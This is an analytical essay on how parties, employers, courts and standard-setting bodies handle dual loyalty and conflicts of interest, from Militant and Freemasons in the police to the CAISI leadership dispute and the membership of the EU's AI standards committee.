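People have long accused religious and ethnic minorities of dual loyalty, often with no evidence of wrongdoing. From 1673 English law required office-holders to reject a central Catholic doctrine, because many Protestants thought Catholics would obey the pope before the king. In 1894 a French military court wrongly convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer, of spying for Germany, and antisemitic newspapers treated his religion as proof. In 1942 the US government began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. Most were American citizens, and nobody had examined their cases individually.

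Jewish citizens are still accused of being more loyal to Israel, or to Jews worldwide, than to their own countries. The accusation is common enough that the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which many governments use, gives it as an example.

John F. Kennedy faced the charge of dual loyalty as a Catholic running for president in 1960. He told a meeting of Protestant ministers that he would not take instructions from his church on public matters, and that he would resign if his conscience and the national interest ever conflicted. Voters could check whether he kept these promises about his conduct, but he could not have proved anything about his inner loyalties.

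A good reason to base rules on what people do is that an official can show that they have no role in a group and have made it no promises, but cannot prove that they feel no sympathy for it. Such rules are also harder to turn against a whole minority, although a hostile manager can still enforce them selectively.

### Labour and Militant

Britain's Labour Party wrote a rule against organised groups in 1946, after the Communist Party had asked to affiliate. The Labour Party's *Rule Book 2025* (2025) still bars a political organisation from affiliating if it has its own "programme, principles and policy". It also bars one that produces separate propaganda, has local branches, promotes election candidates or owes allegiance to an organisation abroad. The rule depends on the group's structure and aims, not on what any particular member has done.

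Labour used it against Militant, a Trotskyist group that took its name from a newspaper launched in 1964. Militant's supporters worked inside Labour to win the party over to revolutionary socialism, and they led its youth wing from the early 1970s. A Labour official, Reg Underhill, reported on their methods in 1975. For several years the party's National Executive Committee (NEC) rejected his and others' attempts to expel them.

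In 1982 an internal inquiry concluded that Militant was a centrally controlled organisation working inside the party in breach of the rule. The NEC banned Militant and, in February 1983, expelled the five members of the newspaper's editorial board.

Those five were easy to identify because they ran the paper. Militant's leaders said that it had no members, only readers and supporters, so Labour needed evidence to expel anyone else, for example that the person had sold the paper or spoken at Militant meetings. Two Militant supporters became Labour MPs four months after the first expulsions, and the party did not expel them until 1991. Labour also made procedural mistakes. In 1986 the High Court stopped NEC members who had investigated Militant's supporters in Liverpool from also judging them, and Labour set up a separate disciplinary body, the National Constitutional Committee.

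The current rules make expulsion much quicker. A member commits a "prohibited act" by joining, funding, helping to run or "otherwise supporting" any political organisation that the NEC, "in its absolute discretion", declares inimical to Labour's aims and values. The member has 14 days to reply in writing. A panel of at least three NEC members then decides whether it is more likely than not that the member committed the act. The member can appeal to the National Constitutional Committee, but stays out of the party unless the appeal succeeds.

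In disputes about conduct that harms the party, the rule book requires panels to ignore "the mere holding or expression of beliefs and opinions" unless the beliefs are inconsistent with the party's aims and values. This protection is weaker than it looks, because panels mostly judge people who disagree with the leadership about those values.

The NEC's discretion is the part most open to abuse. In July 2021 it banned four groups, according to LabourList's *Job cuts, group bans, complaints, codes* (2021). They included Socialist Appeal, which had grown out of Militant, and Labour Against the Witchhunt, which campaigned against expulsions. The next month, the film director Ken Loach said that Labour had expelled him for refusing to disown people it had already thrown out.

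The NEC banned three more groups in March 2022. LabourList's *Labour NEC bans three more groups “not compatible” with party rules* (2022) described one as an apparent merger of two groups from the earlier list. Another, the Labour Left Alliance, had close links to banned organisations and ties to people Labour had expelled, though the NEC also objected to its stance on antisemitism in the party. A party may have good reasons for each of these bans, but once links to a banned group count against the next group, the list can grow without anyone showing that the new group gives its members orders.

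#### Why the Co-operative Party is allowed

The Co-operative Party has its own programme, branches and membership, which on a plain reading are most of the features for which Labour bars other groups. Labour exempts organisations "associated under a national agreement" with it, and has had such an agreement with the Co-operative Party since 1927. People may belong to both parties, and some candidates stand for both as "Labour and Co-operative". The Co-operative Party does not run candidates against Labour.

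Voters and colleagues can see the tie, and the two parties have agreed in advance what happens when both want the same seat. Militant's supporters offered Labour neither openness nor an agreement. The comparison suggests that a second loyalty is easier to accept when it is open and both organisations have agreed its terms. However, openness helps only if the two organisations have compatible aims, and Labour would hardly have signed such an agreement with a group that wanted to replace its leaders.

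### Under another organisation's discipline

The Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), the largest socialist organisation in the United States, adopted a narrower rule, under which it could expel members who were "under the discipline of any self-defined democratic centralist organization". Members of such organisations may debate a decision before it is made, but must then support it in public and act on it, even if they voted against it.

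The DSA clause addressed the worry about dual loyalty much more directly, because it applied when another organisation could tell a member how to vote at a DSA meeting. Members could hold revolutionary views, and could join an internal faction that met and campaigned, without breaking it. The clause also required notice of the charges and a hearing.

The clause was fairly simple to apply because the evidence could come from the outside group's own description of itself, but a group could easily evade it by dropping the label while keeping the discipline. Enforcement was patchy. In 2021 Kshama Sawant, a member of Seattle's city council, publicly joined the DSA while she was a leading member of Socialist Alternative, a party that came out of the same international movement as Militant.

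Your Party, a left-wing British party that Jeremy Corbyn and Zarah Sultana launched in 2025, soon faced the same problem. In April 2026 its executive committee voted to ban small revolutionary parties that "operate according to principles of democratic centralism", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which has ties to one of the parties concerned. The committee named several, including the Revolutionary Communist Party (formerly Socialist Appeal), and said the list was not exhaustive.

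Members of these parties could report themselves. Otherwise, officials would look for them using public statements, lists of election candidates and information from other members. Action Network's *Stop the Dual Membership Ban Defend a Broad, Democratic Socialist Movement* petition objected that this would encourage members to monitor one another and risked "factional targeting". That is a serious objection to using informants because, while anybody can check a candidate list, a tip from a rival in a local branch may reflect the rivalry more than the person's commitments.

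Parties can make such rules because freedom of association includes some freedom to choose whom to associate with. In ASLEF v United Kingdom (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that a train drivers' union should have been free to expel a member of the far-right British National Party. The expelled driver kept his job. A private advocacy group working on AI could likewise bar its board members from sitting on the board of a lab or a rival campaign. A government department does not have this freedom, because it employs people on behalf of the whole public.

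### Freemasons in the courts and the police

Freemasonry is a fraternal organisation with lodges, ranks and private ceremonies. Some people in Britain have long suspected that Masons in public jobs do each other favours. In 1998 the government began requiring new judges to declare whether they were Freemasons, and asked serving judges to do so voluntarily. It dropped the requirement in 2009, after a review found no evidence that Freemasonry led to improper conduct by judges.

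Two Italian cases had also cast legal doubt on the requirement. In 1996 the Marche region made candidates for certain public posts declare that they were not Freemasons. Italy's main Masonic body, the Grande Oriente d'Italia, challenged this at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in its favour in 2001. The court accepted that the region wanted to reassure the public, but held that people should not be penalised for joining a lawful association if their membership had not led them to do anything wrong.

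A second Italian region, Friuli Venezia Giulia, required only a declaration of membership. In 2007 the court found this discriminatory because members of Masonic and secret associations had to declare their membership, while members of other groups that might pose similar risks did not.

#### The Metropolitan Police policy

On 11 December 2025, London's Metropolitan Police announced that officers and civilian staff must declare past or present membership of any organisation that is hierarchical, keeps its membership confidential and requires members to "support and protect each other". The force named Freemasonry as an example. An officer who deliberately fails to declare membership can face misconduct proceedings.

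The idea came from a 2021 inquiry into how the police had handled the murder of Daniel Morgan, a private detective killed in London in 1987. The inquiry found no evidence that Masonic ties played a part in the murder or damaged the investigations, though officers had suspected this for decades. A police and Home Office working group then found no evidence that Freemasonry was a significant factor in police corruption. It found one case, of a sergeant in another force who lost his job for giving confidential information to fellow Masons.

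In 2025 the Metropolitan Police reviewed its intelligence since 2022 and found 27 reports about Freemasons. Most were anonymous, and many alleged help with promotions, overtime or discipline. One report quoted a message from an officer, apparently a Mason, who wrote that people "tend to bend it a bit when it comes to promotions". The force also surveyed its staff. Only 4.3% of the workforce answered, and about two-thirds of those respondents thought membership affected how the public saw police impartiality.

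The United Grand Lodge of England, two women's Masonic bodies and two serving officers challenged the policy. On 17 February, Mr Justice Chamberlain (2026), in *United Grand Lodge of England R (on the application of) & Ors*, refused to let the case go to a full hearing. He thought it was not arguable that the policy was disproportionate.

His main reason was that the policy requires fairly little. A Freemason can still join the force and win promotion. The declaration goes to a professional standards unit and then to a secure store that five vetted people can open, and line managers don't routinely see it. If a Mason is due to sit on a promotion panel for another Mason, the force can replace one of them without telling anyone why. The police already make recruits disclose much more intimate facts, including their finances, health and sexual partners.

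The claimants argued that the Met itself regarded Freemasonry as "low risk". Chamberlain replied that the risk came from undisclosed membership, not membership itself. He also rejected letting officers decide case by case when to declare their membership, because the public would then have to trust each officer to notice a conflict. By the time of the hearing, 397 officers and staff had declared that they were or had been Freemasons.

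The United Grand Lodge of England said on 24 February that it would not appeal, although it thought the judgment contained "some legal and factual errors" (*Freemasons To Showcase Modern Freemasonry After Judicial Review Application Turned Down*, 2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins legal challenge over Freemasons declaration* repeated that staff had worried about "conflicts of loyalty".

The weakest part of the Met's case is its reliance on suspicion. Many people once suspected Catholic and Jewish officials too, so a rule that let employers investigate any group the public distrusted would be dangerous. The Met's definition of the groups covered is a better safeguard than its evidence. It applies to any group whose members must protect each other, a duty that could plainly conflict with a police officer's. The definition also helped the force avoid the discrimination that the European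 court had found in Friuli Venezia Giulia.

### When governments punish membership

The European court set a clearer limit on dismissals in Vogt v Germany (1995). Dorothea Vogt taught French and German at a secondary school in Lower Saxony. She was an active member of the German Communist Party and stood for it in a state election. She lost her job because German civil servants owed a duty of loyalty to the constitution. The court ruled for her by ten votes to nine.

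The judges accepted that Germany could demand loyalty from its civil servants, especially given its history. But Germany had applied this duty equally to every civil servant, whatever their job. Vogt's post carried no security risk, and nobody had shown that she had tried to indoctrinate her pupils. Dismissal was also a very severe penalty for a teacher, since the state ran nearly all the schools she could work in. Germany's constitutional court had not banned her party. The vote was narrow, and an official with access to secret files might have lost the case.

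American courts reached similar limits in cases on several laws aimed at Communists. Elfbrandt v Russell (1966) concerned an Arizona loyalty oath. A state employee who took the oath could face dismissal and a perjury charge for knowingly belonging to the Communist Party or another group that aimed to overthrow the government. Barbara Elfbrandt, a Quaker teacher, refused to take it because she could not tell what it covered. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it punished people who had joined such a group without intending to further its illegal aims.

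Eugene Robel, a member of the Communist Party, worked as a machinist at a shipyard in Seattle. A federal law made it a crime for party members to work at any plant the government had designated as a defence facility. In United States v Robel (1967), the Supreme Court threw out the charge against him. It agreed that Congress could protect sensitive defence jobs from sabotage and spying. But the law treated active and passive members alike, and did not distinguish between jobs with access to secrets and jobs without. Congress could have used narrower means, such as screening people for sensitive posts.

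#### Membership lists and donor lists

Forcing a group to disclose its members can also punish them. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the names and addresses of everyone in the state who belonged to the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation for Black Americans. When the organisation refused, a state court fined it $100,000. In NAACP v Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, which had shown that members had lost jobs and faced threats and violence after their names became public.

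In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v Bonta (2021), the court applied the same principle to a group with very different politics. California required charities to file forms naming their largest donors with the state attorney general. The foundation, which has links to the industrialist Charles Koch, said that this would expose its supporters to harassment. California had promised to keep the names confidential, but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms online. The state rarely used the forms to start fraud investigations. The court struck down the requirement by six votes to three because it was not narrowly tailored to the state's need to police fraud.

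Bonta is the main legal obstacle to a law that would make every sponsor of congressional staff, such as the Horizon fellowship, publish the names of all its donors. A law that covered only large donors would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

#### What the cases have in common

No court has adopted a single test for all these situations, but the judges asked similar questions: whether the person had actively committed to something that conflicted with the job, whether the post was sensitive enough for that to matter, and whether the government could have protected itself by narrower means. Vogt lost her job under a rule that applied regardless of post. Robel faced prosecution under one that applied regardless of his post or how active he was. The Met's policy also covers every post, but it survived because a confidential declaration is about as narrow a measure as an employer could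 use.

The test needs some adjustment before anyone applies it to AI. The American loyalty cases concerned groups that the government accused of planning its overthrow. Groups that want AI slowed down or deregulated nearly always have lawful aims, so there is even less reason to sack their members. But an employer can take somebody off a single file without showing that the group's aims are unlawful. The federal impartiality rule already works this way, and it covers active participants but not people who only pay dues.

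In Europe, people in private jobs have some protection as well. Arthur Redfearn drove disabled passengers, most of them of Asian origin, in Bradford until his employer dismissed him in 2004 because he had been elected as a British National Party councillor. Nobody had complained about his driving or behaviour. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had failed to protect him, because he had not worked there long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. Parliament then removed the minimum period of service for people dismissed for their political opinions or affiliation.

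### What civil servants may do in politics

Impartiality codes offer a model because they mostly regulate activity rather than membership. The British Civil Service Management Code divides staff by the nature of their work. Senior officials and those in the grades just below them may join a party, but may not run for Parliament, hold national party office, canvass for a candidate or speak publicly on matters of national political controversy. Other office staff can do these things with permission, and the most junior grades are largely unrestricted.

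In Ahmed v United Kingdom (1998), the European Court of Human Rights upheld rules that barred senior local council officers from running for office or campaigning for a party, though they could still belong to one. The court accepted that councillors of every party needed advisers they could trust, and noted that the rules covered particular posts and visibly partisan acts.

In the United States, the Hatch Act of 1939 bars federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election, running in partisan elections or campaigning at work. Most may campaign in their own time, but career members of the Senior Executive Service and staff of the FBI, the CIA and some other agencies may not take an active part in party campaigns even then.

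The two systems treat campaigning on AI policy very differently. The British code would bar an adviser in a restricted grade at the AI Security Institute from speaking at a weekend rally for a licensing law if licensing had become a matter of national controversy. An adviser in Washington could give the same speech without breaking the Hatch Act, because the act covers parties and candidates and a licensing campaign involves neither. The British rule protects impartiality better but stops more people from speaking, including some whose work has nothing to do with licensing.

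### Collin Burns

The clearest recent dispute over a tie of this kind concerned a former employer rather than a party or movement. In April 2026 the US government chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, which tests frontier models, but he was out within days.

MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration. It had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns had been "ousted just four days into his tenure". He said many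 people believed hostility towards Anthropic was the cause, and asked the department for its justification.

The Commerce Department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman said Fall would bring "scientific leadership".

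These accounts conflict over whether Burns had really started the job. They conflict less over why he lost it, because the department said why it liked Fall but not why it had changed its mind about Burns. The Post's version fits the timing and the quarrel with Anthropic, but it relies on unnamed sources, while the department's statement is on the record.

Burns had a real conflict of interest. He had been at Anthropic since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, and CAISI tests Anthropic's models. The ordinary rules would have kept him out of specific matters involving Anthropic for a year after he left the company, and out of much more if he still owned its shares. A director who can't discuss one of the leading labs makes a testing body's work harder, so an administration could reasonably have preferred somebody else from the beginning. It also has wide freedom to choose who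 is in charge, and dropping Burns may well have been lawful.

But if the Post is right, the White House removed Burns because of a dispute between his old employer and the government, in which he had no known part, rather than to manage a conflict of interest. By the test that courts applied to Vogt and Robel, his job was sensitive, but there was no evidence that he was still committed to Anthropic, and the White House had narrower options than removing him. The same administration let David Sacks shape AI policy while he and his firm kept hundreds of investments with ties to AI. An employer worried about lab ties as such would have treated Sacks at least as strictly.

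Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that the head of NIST took over as acting director. The Burns affair may do its most lasting harm to recruitment, because even if lab researchers sell their shares and accept a year's recusal, they can't change having once worked for a company that later falls out with the president.

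### What could an AI employer ask?

Suppose a government testing body wants to know whether recruits have ties to organised groups. The table gives some questions it might consider.

| Question | What it targets | Should the employer ask it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you an effective altruist?" | Belief and identity | No |
| "Have you been to events run by a network that AI investors fund?" | Social contact | No |
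| "Have you signed a public statement about AI?" | Opinion | Rarely, and only for posts that need visible neutrality |
| "Do you hold any role, paid or unpaid, in a group that campaigns or lobbies on AI?" | Activity | Yes |
| "Have you promised anyone outside government how you will act in this job, or agreed to consult them?" | A commitment to act | Yes |
| "Will you keep unpublished results from everyone outside, including groups you support?" | Conduct in the job | Yes |

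Asking applicants whether they are effective altruists would produce very little useful information. The movement has no membership roll and no one who can give followers orders. One applicant may answer yes because they give a tenth of their income to malaria charities, while another who agrees with the movement's leading thinkers about AI may dislike the label and truthfully answer no. The movement also wouldn't meet the Met's definition, because it has no confidential membership and no duty to protect fellow members.

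Some people connected to the movement have ties that an employer should know about. One may sit on a committee that awards grants to AI campaigners, and another may depend on such a grant. The question about roles would reveal the first tie, and the funding line of an ordinary declaration would reveal the second. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported that a White House adviser and staff he brought in had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. An employer can look into funding and hiring ties like these without asking what anybody believes.

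An employer should treat industry-backed networks in the same way as other organised groups. Leading the Future, a political fundraising network that opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, started in 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An official who has attended its receptions, or agrees with it, has done nothing the employer needs to manage. An official who helps it decide which candidates to attack has an active role, and should give up that role before writing AI rules. A private group chat of founders and officials is harder to classify, because its membership is confidential but it usually has no hierarchy and members have no duty to do anything. However the chat is classified, an official who uses it to share draft rules has breached confidentiality.

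One way to check a proposed question is to swap the names. If a manager would ask applicants about effective altruism but be embarrassed to ask whether they admire a particular venture capitalist, the original question is probably about belief.

**Public pledges.** The wording of a pledge matters more than its subject. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Signing it showed what someone thought governments should do, but doesn't bind them to do anything in a later job. A recruit can carry out a lawful policy they once argued against. Giving What We Can, an organisation close to effective altruism, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, which doesn't bind their decisions at work.

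A promise about official decisions is different. Since 1986 the campaigner Grover Norquist has asked American politicians to sign a pledge to oppose all income tax increases. Voters can take the pledge into account when they choose a legislator. But a civil servant who has promised to reject or approve every application to train a larger model has decided the cases before reading the files. They should withdraw the promise publicly or do another job.

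#### Acting on the answers

The model declaration for an AI policy adviser could include one more line, such as "I hold these roles in groups that campaign on AI, and have made these commitments about how I will act in office." An adviser with neither would write "none", even if they belonged to several groups. The Met's arrangements for storing declarations would suit this line. A few vetted staff would hold the details, and a manager would learn only which files to reassign.

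A dishonest recruit could still write "none", and a group that directs its members will probably tell them to, as some critics believed Militant did. But a false answer to a precise question is misconduct, and an employer can later prove it from emails or minutes, which nobody can do for a lie about being an effective altruist.

The employer's response should depend on what the person has done. Suppose an examiner at a testing body belongs to a group that petitions the body to block a model from Lab A. If the examiner only pays dues, the employer doesn't need to act. If the examiner sits on the group's steering committee, they should leave the committee or stay out of the Lab A test. If they send the group an unpublished test report, the employer can dismiss them for the leak, just as it could if they had sent the report to Lab A.

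## How do standard-setting bodies handle members sent by interested parties?

Standard-setting bodies usually let interested people take part but try to stop any one interest from controlling the result. A standard is an agreed technical specification, such as the shape of a plug or the steps for checking an AI system for bias. Most people who know enough to write one work for companies that will have to follow it, and companies tend to ignore voluntary standards they had no part in. A standards committee that recused everyone with an interest would be nearly empty, whereas a government testing body can give an examiner's file to someone else.

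### Four ways to fill the seats

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules that carry email and web traffic, has no members and takes no formal votes. Anyone can join a working group, but as an individual, not as a delegate of an employer. The chair decides whether there is "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains why a chair shouldn't simply count supporters and objectors. A few people who have found a real technical flaw can hold up a proposal that a hundred others like, and newcomers who merely say they agree add nothing to the case for it, however many they are.

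That is a good defence against packing a meeting, but it relies on the judgement of a chair who also has an employer. Some IETF rules do take employers into account. Participants must disclose any patent they know of that covers a proposal they are working on, if they or their employer own it. Ten volunteers choose the IETF's leaders, and no more than two of the volunteers may have the same main affiliation.

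Commercial interests seem to slow the IETF down. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, found that between 1993 and 2003, as the internet turned from a research network into a business, working groups with a larger share of company participants took longer to agree on standards. He found no such delay for informational documents, which nobody has to follow. If company engineers were just slower, or worked on harder subjects, those documents should have taken longer too. Simcoe did not measure whether the finished standards favoured anyone, and some delays may have come from people objecting to bad proposals.

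The IEEE Standards Association, best known for Wi-Fi, makes participants declare their affiliations. People count as affiliated with whoever pays for them to take part, including a client or sponsor, so a consultant paid by a chip maker can't just answer "self-employed". The association also forbids "dominance", where one person, organisation or type of interest has so much influence that other views don't get a fair hearing.

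In June 2006 the association suspended a working group on mobile broadband, citing a lack of transparency and possible dominance. Intel and Motorola had complained about the influence of their rival Qualcomm, and the group's chair had been a consultant to Qualcomm. The association replaced the group's leaders and later gave each organisation one vote, however many people it sent. One vote per organisation is much easier to enforce than a ban on dominance, though it doesn't stop organisations from voting together.

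The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American bodies that write standards, looks at the mix of interests among the members who must reach consensus. Traditionally, no interest category may make up more than one-third of that group for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard (ANSI, 2021). The categories depend on the subject. An ANSI notice for a standard on the qualifications of fire service analysts lists nine, including manufacturers, labour, insurers, consumers and enforcing authorities.

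Accounting is the exception. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the rules for American company accounts, has seven full-time members who must cut ties with their former employers. In 1973 it replaced a part-time board whose critics doubted that members could set rules independently while keeping their jobs at accounting firms and companies. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules most other large economies use, also requires its full-time members to cut ties. It forbids secondments and any right to return to an old employer, so a full-time member can't be on leave from a company, as some of the US Tech Force's recruits are.

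This independence depends on secure funding. Since 2002 American listed companies have had to pay a fee that supports the FASB, so the board does not have to ask them for donations. The foundation behind the IASB has relied partly on voluntary contributions, including some from the largest accounting firms.

People who cut ties with a former employer still keep what they learned there. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, found that FASB members from financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant but less reliable, partly because they favoured valuing assets at current prices. However, FASB's trustees did not appoint members at random, and may have chosen financiers when such rules were already coming.

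An AI standards board set up like accounting's would have to persuade engineers to give up their lab equity. After a few years away from a lab, they might also know little about its newest models. Time away doesn't matter much in accounting because the field changes slowly.

### Strong views and secret clients

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises research for governments and does not set standards, but like standard-setting bodies, it depends on experts with outside commitments. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for not having one. The policy covers the panel's leaders, report authors, review editors and technical staff. They must declare, on confidential forms, any interest that could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage.

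The IPCC distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest. An author who holds a view but doesn't stand to gain from it has no conflict, and the panel deals with strong views by choosing author teams with a range of perspectives. Courts have drawn a similar distinction between belief and commitment for public employees. The IPCC's distinction would suit an AI body well.

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, asks people in its policy groups to publish statements of interest. For years an exemption let lawyers and consultants withhold a client's name if their professional duties required it. Companies that run and sell domain names objected to negotiating with people whose backers they could not identify. In 2023 their representatives blocked a revision of the rules that would have kept the exemption. The next year ICANN proposed a stricter code that would exclude people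 from the discussion if they could not say whom they represented.

ICANN's stricter proposal seems right. Lawyers often have good reason to keep a client's name secret when they give private advice, but helping to write rules for others is a different job. Even if colleagues can't judge how much to discount a consultant's arguments, a chair needs the client's name to count how many seats one client is paying for.

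### Packing the room

In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American body, was deciding whether its electrical code should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law. An expert panel had backed the proposal, but it still needed a majority at the annual meeting, where any member could vote and almost anyone could join.

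Steel conduit manufacturers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest manufacturer, signed up 155 of them, including sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and expenses. Its leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct their votes. None of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

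The plastic conduit maker Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally allows. The Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to two in Allied Tube v Indian Head (1988). It accepted that private bodies may let people with economic interests write standards, but only because fair procedures are supposed to stop those people from using the process to shut out competitors.

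Balancing an expert panel is of little use if an unbalanced meeting makes the final decision. The NFPA now lets people vote at the annual meeting only if they have been members for at least 180 days. A determined company could still sign up voters that far ahead, but it could no longer bring in new ones once it saw that it was losing.

#### Microsoft's document format

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) seeks balance by giving each country one vote. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt Office Open XML, the file format behind Word and Excel. Governments increasingly preferred document formats that any company could use, and ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM supported.

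In Sweden, more than 20 companies joined the national committee shortly before it voted that August. Most were Microsoft partners, and they swung the result to yes. A Microsoft employee had suggested to partners that they would get marketing support in return. Microsoft said this was one employee's mistake. The Swedish standards institute cancelled the vote, officially because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

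Several countries also became full participants in the ISO committee just before the international ballot. The format still fell short in September 2007, when 17 of 32 participating countries voted for it, fewer than the two-thirds it needed. After a week of talks in Geneva about changes to the text, some countries switched their votes, and it passed in March 2008 with 24 of 32.

People still dispute whether that result was fair. Microsoft accused IBM of organising the opposition, and both companies lobbied national bodies hard. In Norway, the standards institute voted yes although most of its committee opposed it, and 13 members later resigned. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed over the procedure, but ISO rejected the appeals. The Swedish case is good evidence of packing in one country, but it doesn't show that packing decided the international vote, because some countries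 may have changed their minds when the text improved.

According to the head of one of the committee's working groups, many of the new participants took no interest in the committee's other business, and several ballots failed because too few countries voted. ISO can now downgrade countries that persistently fail to vote, and its code of conduct asks participants to put the benefit of the international community above that of any organisation. A company could obey both rules and still encourage its partners to join a national committee.

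### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as managing risk and using suitable data, and leaves much of the detail to standards. Once the European Commission has approved a "harmonised standard" and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through a joint committee called JTC 21.

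JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part in the committee, then added people identified by conference profiles or other people's posts.

It found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had at least four current employees on the list.

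Corporate Europe Observatory admitted that the list was incomplete but saw no reason to think it was biased. That is a bit optimistic, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise committee work than a civil servant does. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200 but agreed that industry was still in the majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

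The European Commission gave a different picture a year later, in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a survey that JTC 21 had started in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts.

The difference could come from changes in membership, from different categories, or both. For example, a self-employed consultant might count as independent in the survey and as corporate in the campaigners' list. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on a private platform. The Commission can't easily check either, because the membership list on that platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

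CEN and CENELEC did not answer the campaigners' request for a list of participants, and their statement attached to the Commission's reply gave no breakdown of the membership. In it, they cited their rule against sharing working documents with outsiders and pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

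One of the campaigners' complaints seems overstated. They quote the committee's code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation, but the longer version in the Commission's reply forbids this only when someone passes on information that isn't in the official minutes. Such a rule can help people speak freely in a meeting, but it doesn't justify hiding who belongs to the committee.

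#### One company in several delegations

National delegations cast the votes in JTC 21, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Four organisations receive EU money to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. Corporate interests held 56% of the places on France's national AI committee, 50% on Britain's and 58% on the Netherlands', according to campaigners' figures reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025).

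An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands together and made very similar points. "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager," the expert said. A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described an expert for one country defending a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but they could influence how the committee reached it.

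Consultants make coordination harder to spot because speakers at meetings are identified by name and country, and consultants don't have to say publicly who is paying them. Adopting the IEEE's definition of affiliation would solve most of this problem.

Having more participants has not always been enough for one side to win. Some participants wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. Other experts objected that it covered risks to the organisation using AI, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and the Commission eventually ruled the international standard unsuitable. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management.

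The Commission's review is a real check on the committee's work, but it depends on reviewers noticing what is wrong or missing. The Commission has decided to use its own staff instead of outside consultants, and about a dozen officials went through all the drafts in February 2025. No study seems to have traced whose proposals ended up in JTC 21's drafts, so the evidence on how its membership affects their content is still anecdotal.

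#### The ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory asked that JTC 21 follow rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that independent experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this rule to JTC 21 would shut out the companies that make AI systems. It also said someone would first have to assess how publishing the committee's membership or documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

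The Commission is right that a ban on conflicts would make the committee unworkable. But the campaigners had also asked for a public list of affiliations and for consultants to name their clients. These measures would exclude only people who insisted on secrecy. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, so it is hard to see how publishing a list of committee members would lose them money.

On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the European Commission. According to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accountable and would properly review the results. But she encouraged the Commission to press both bodies to be more open. Her suggestions do not require them to publish anything.

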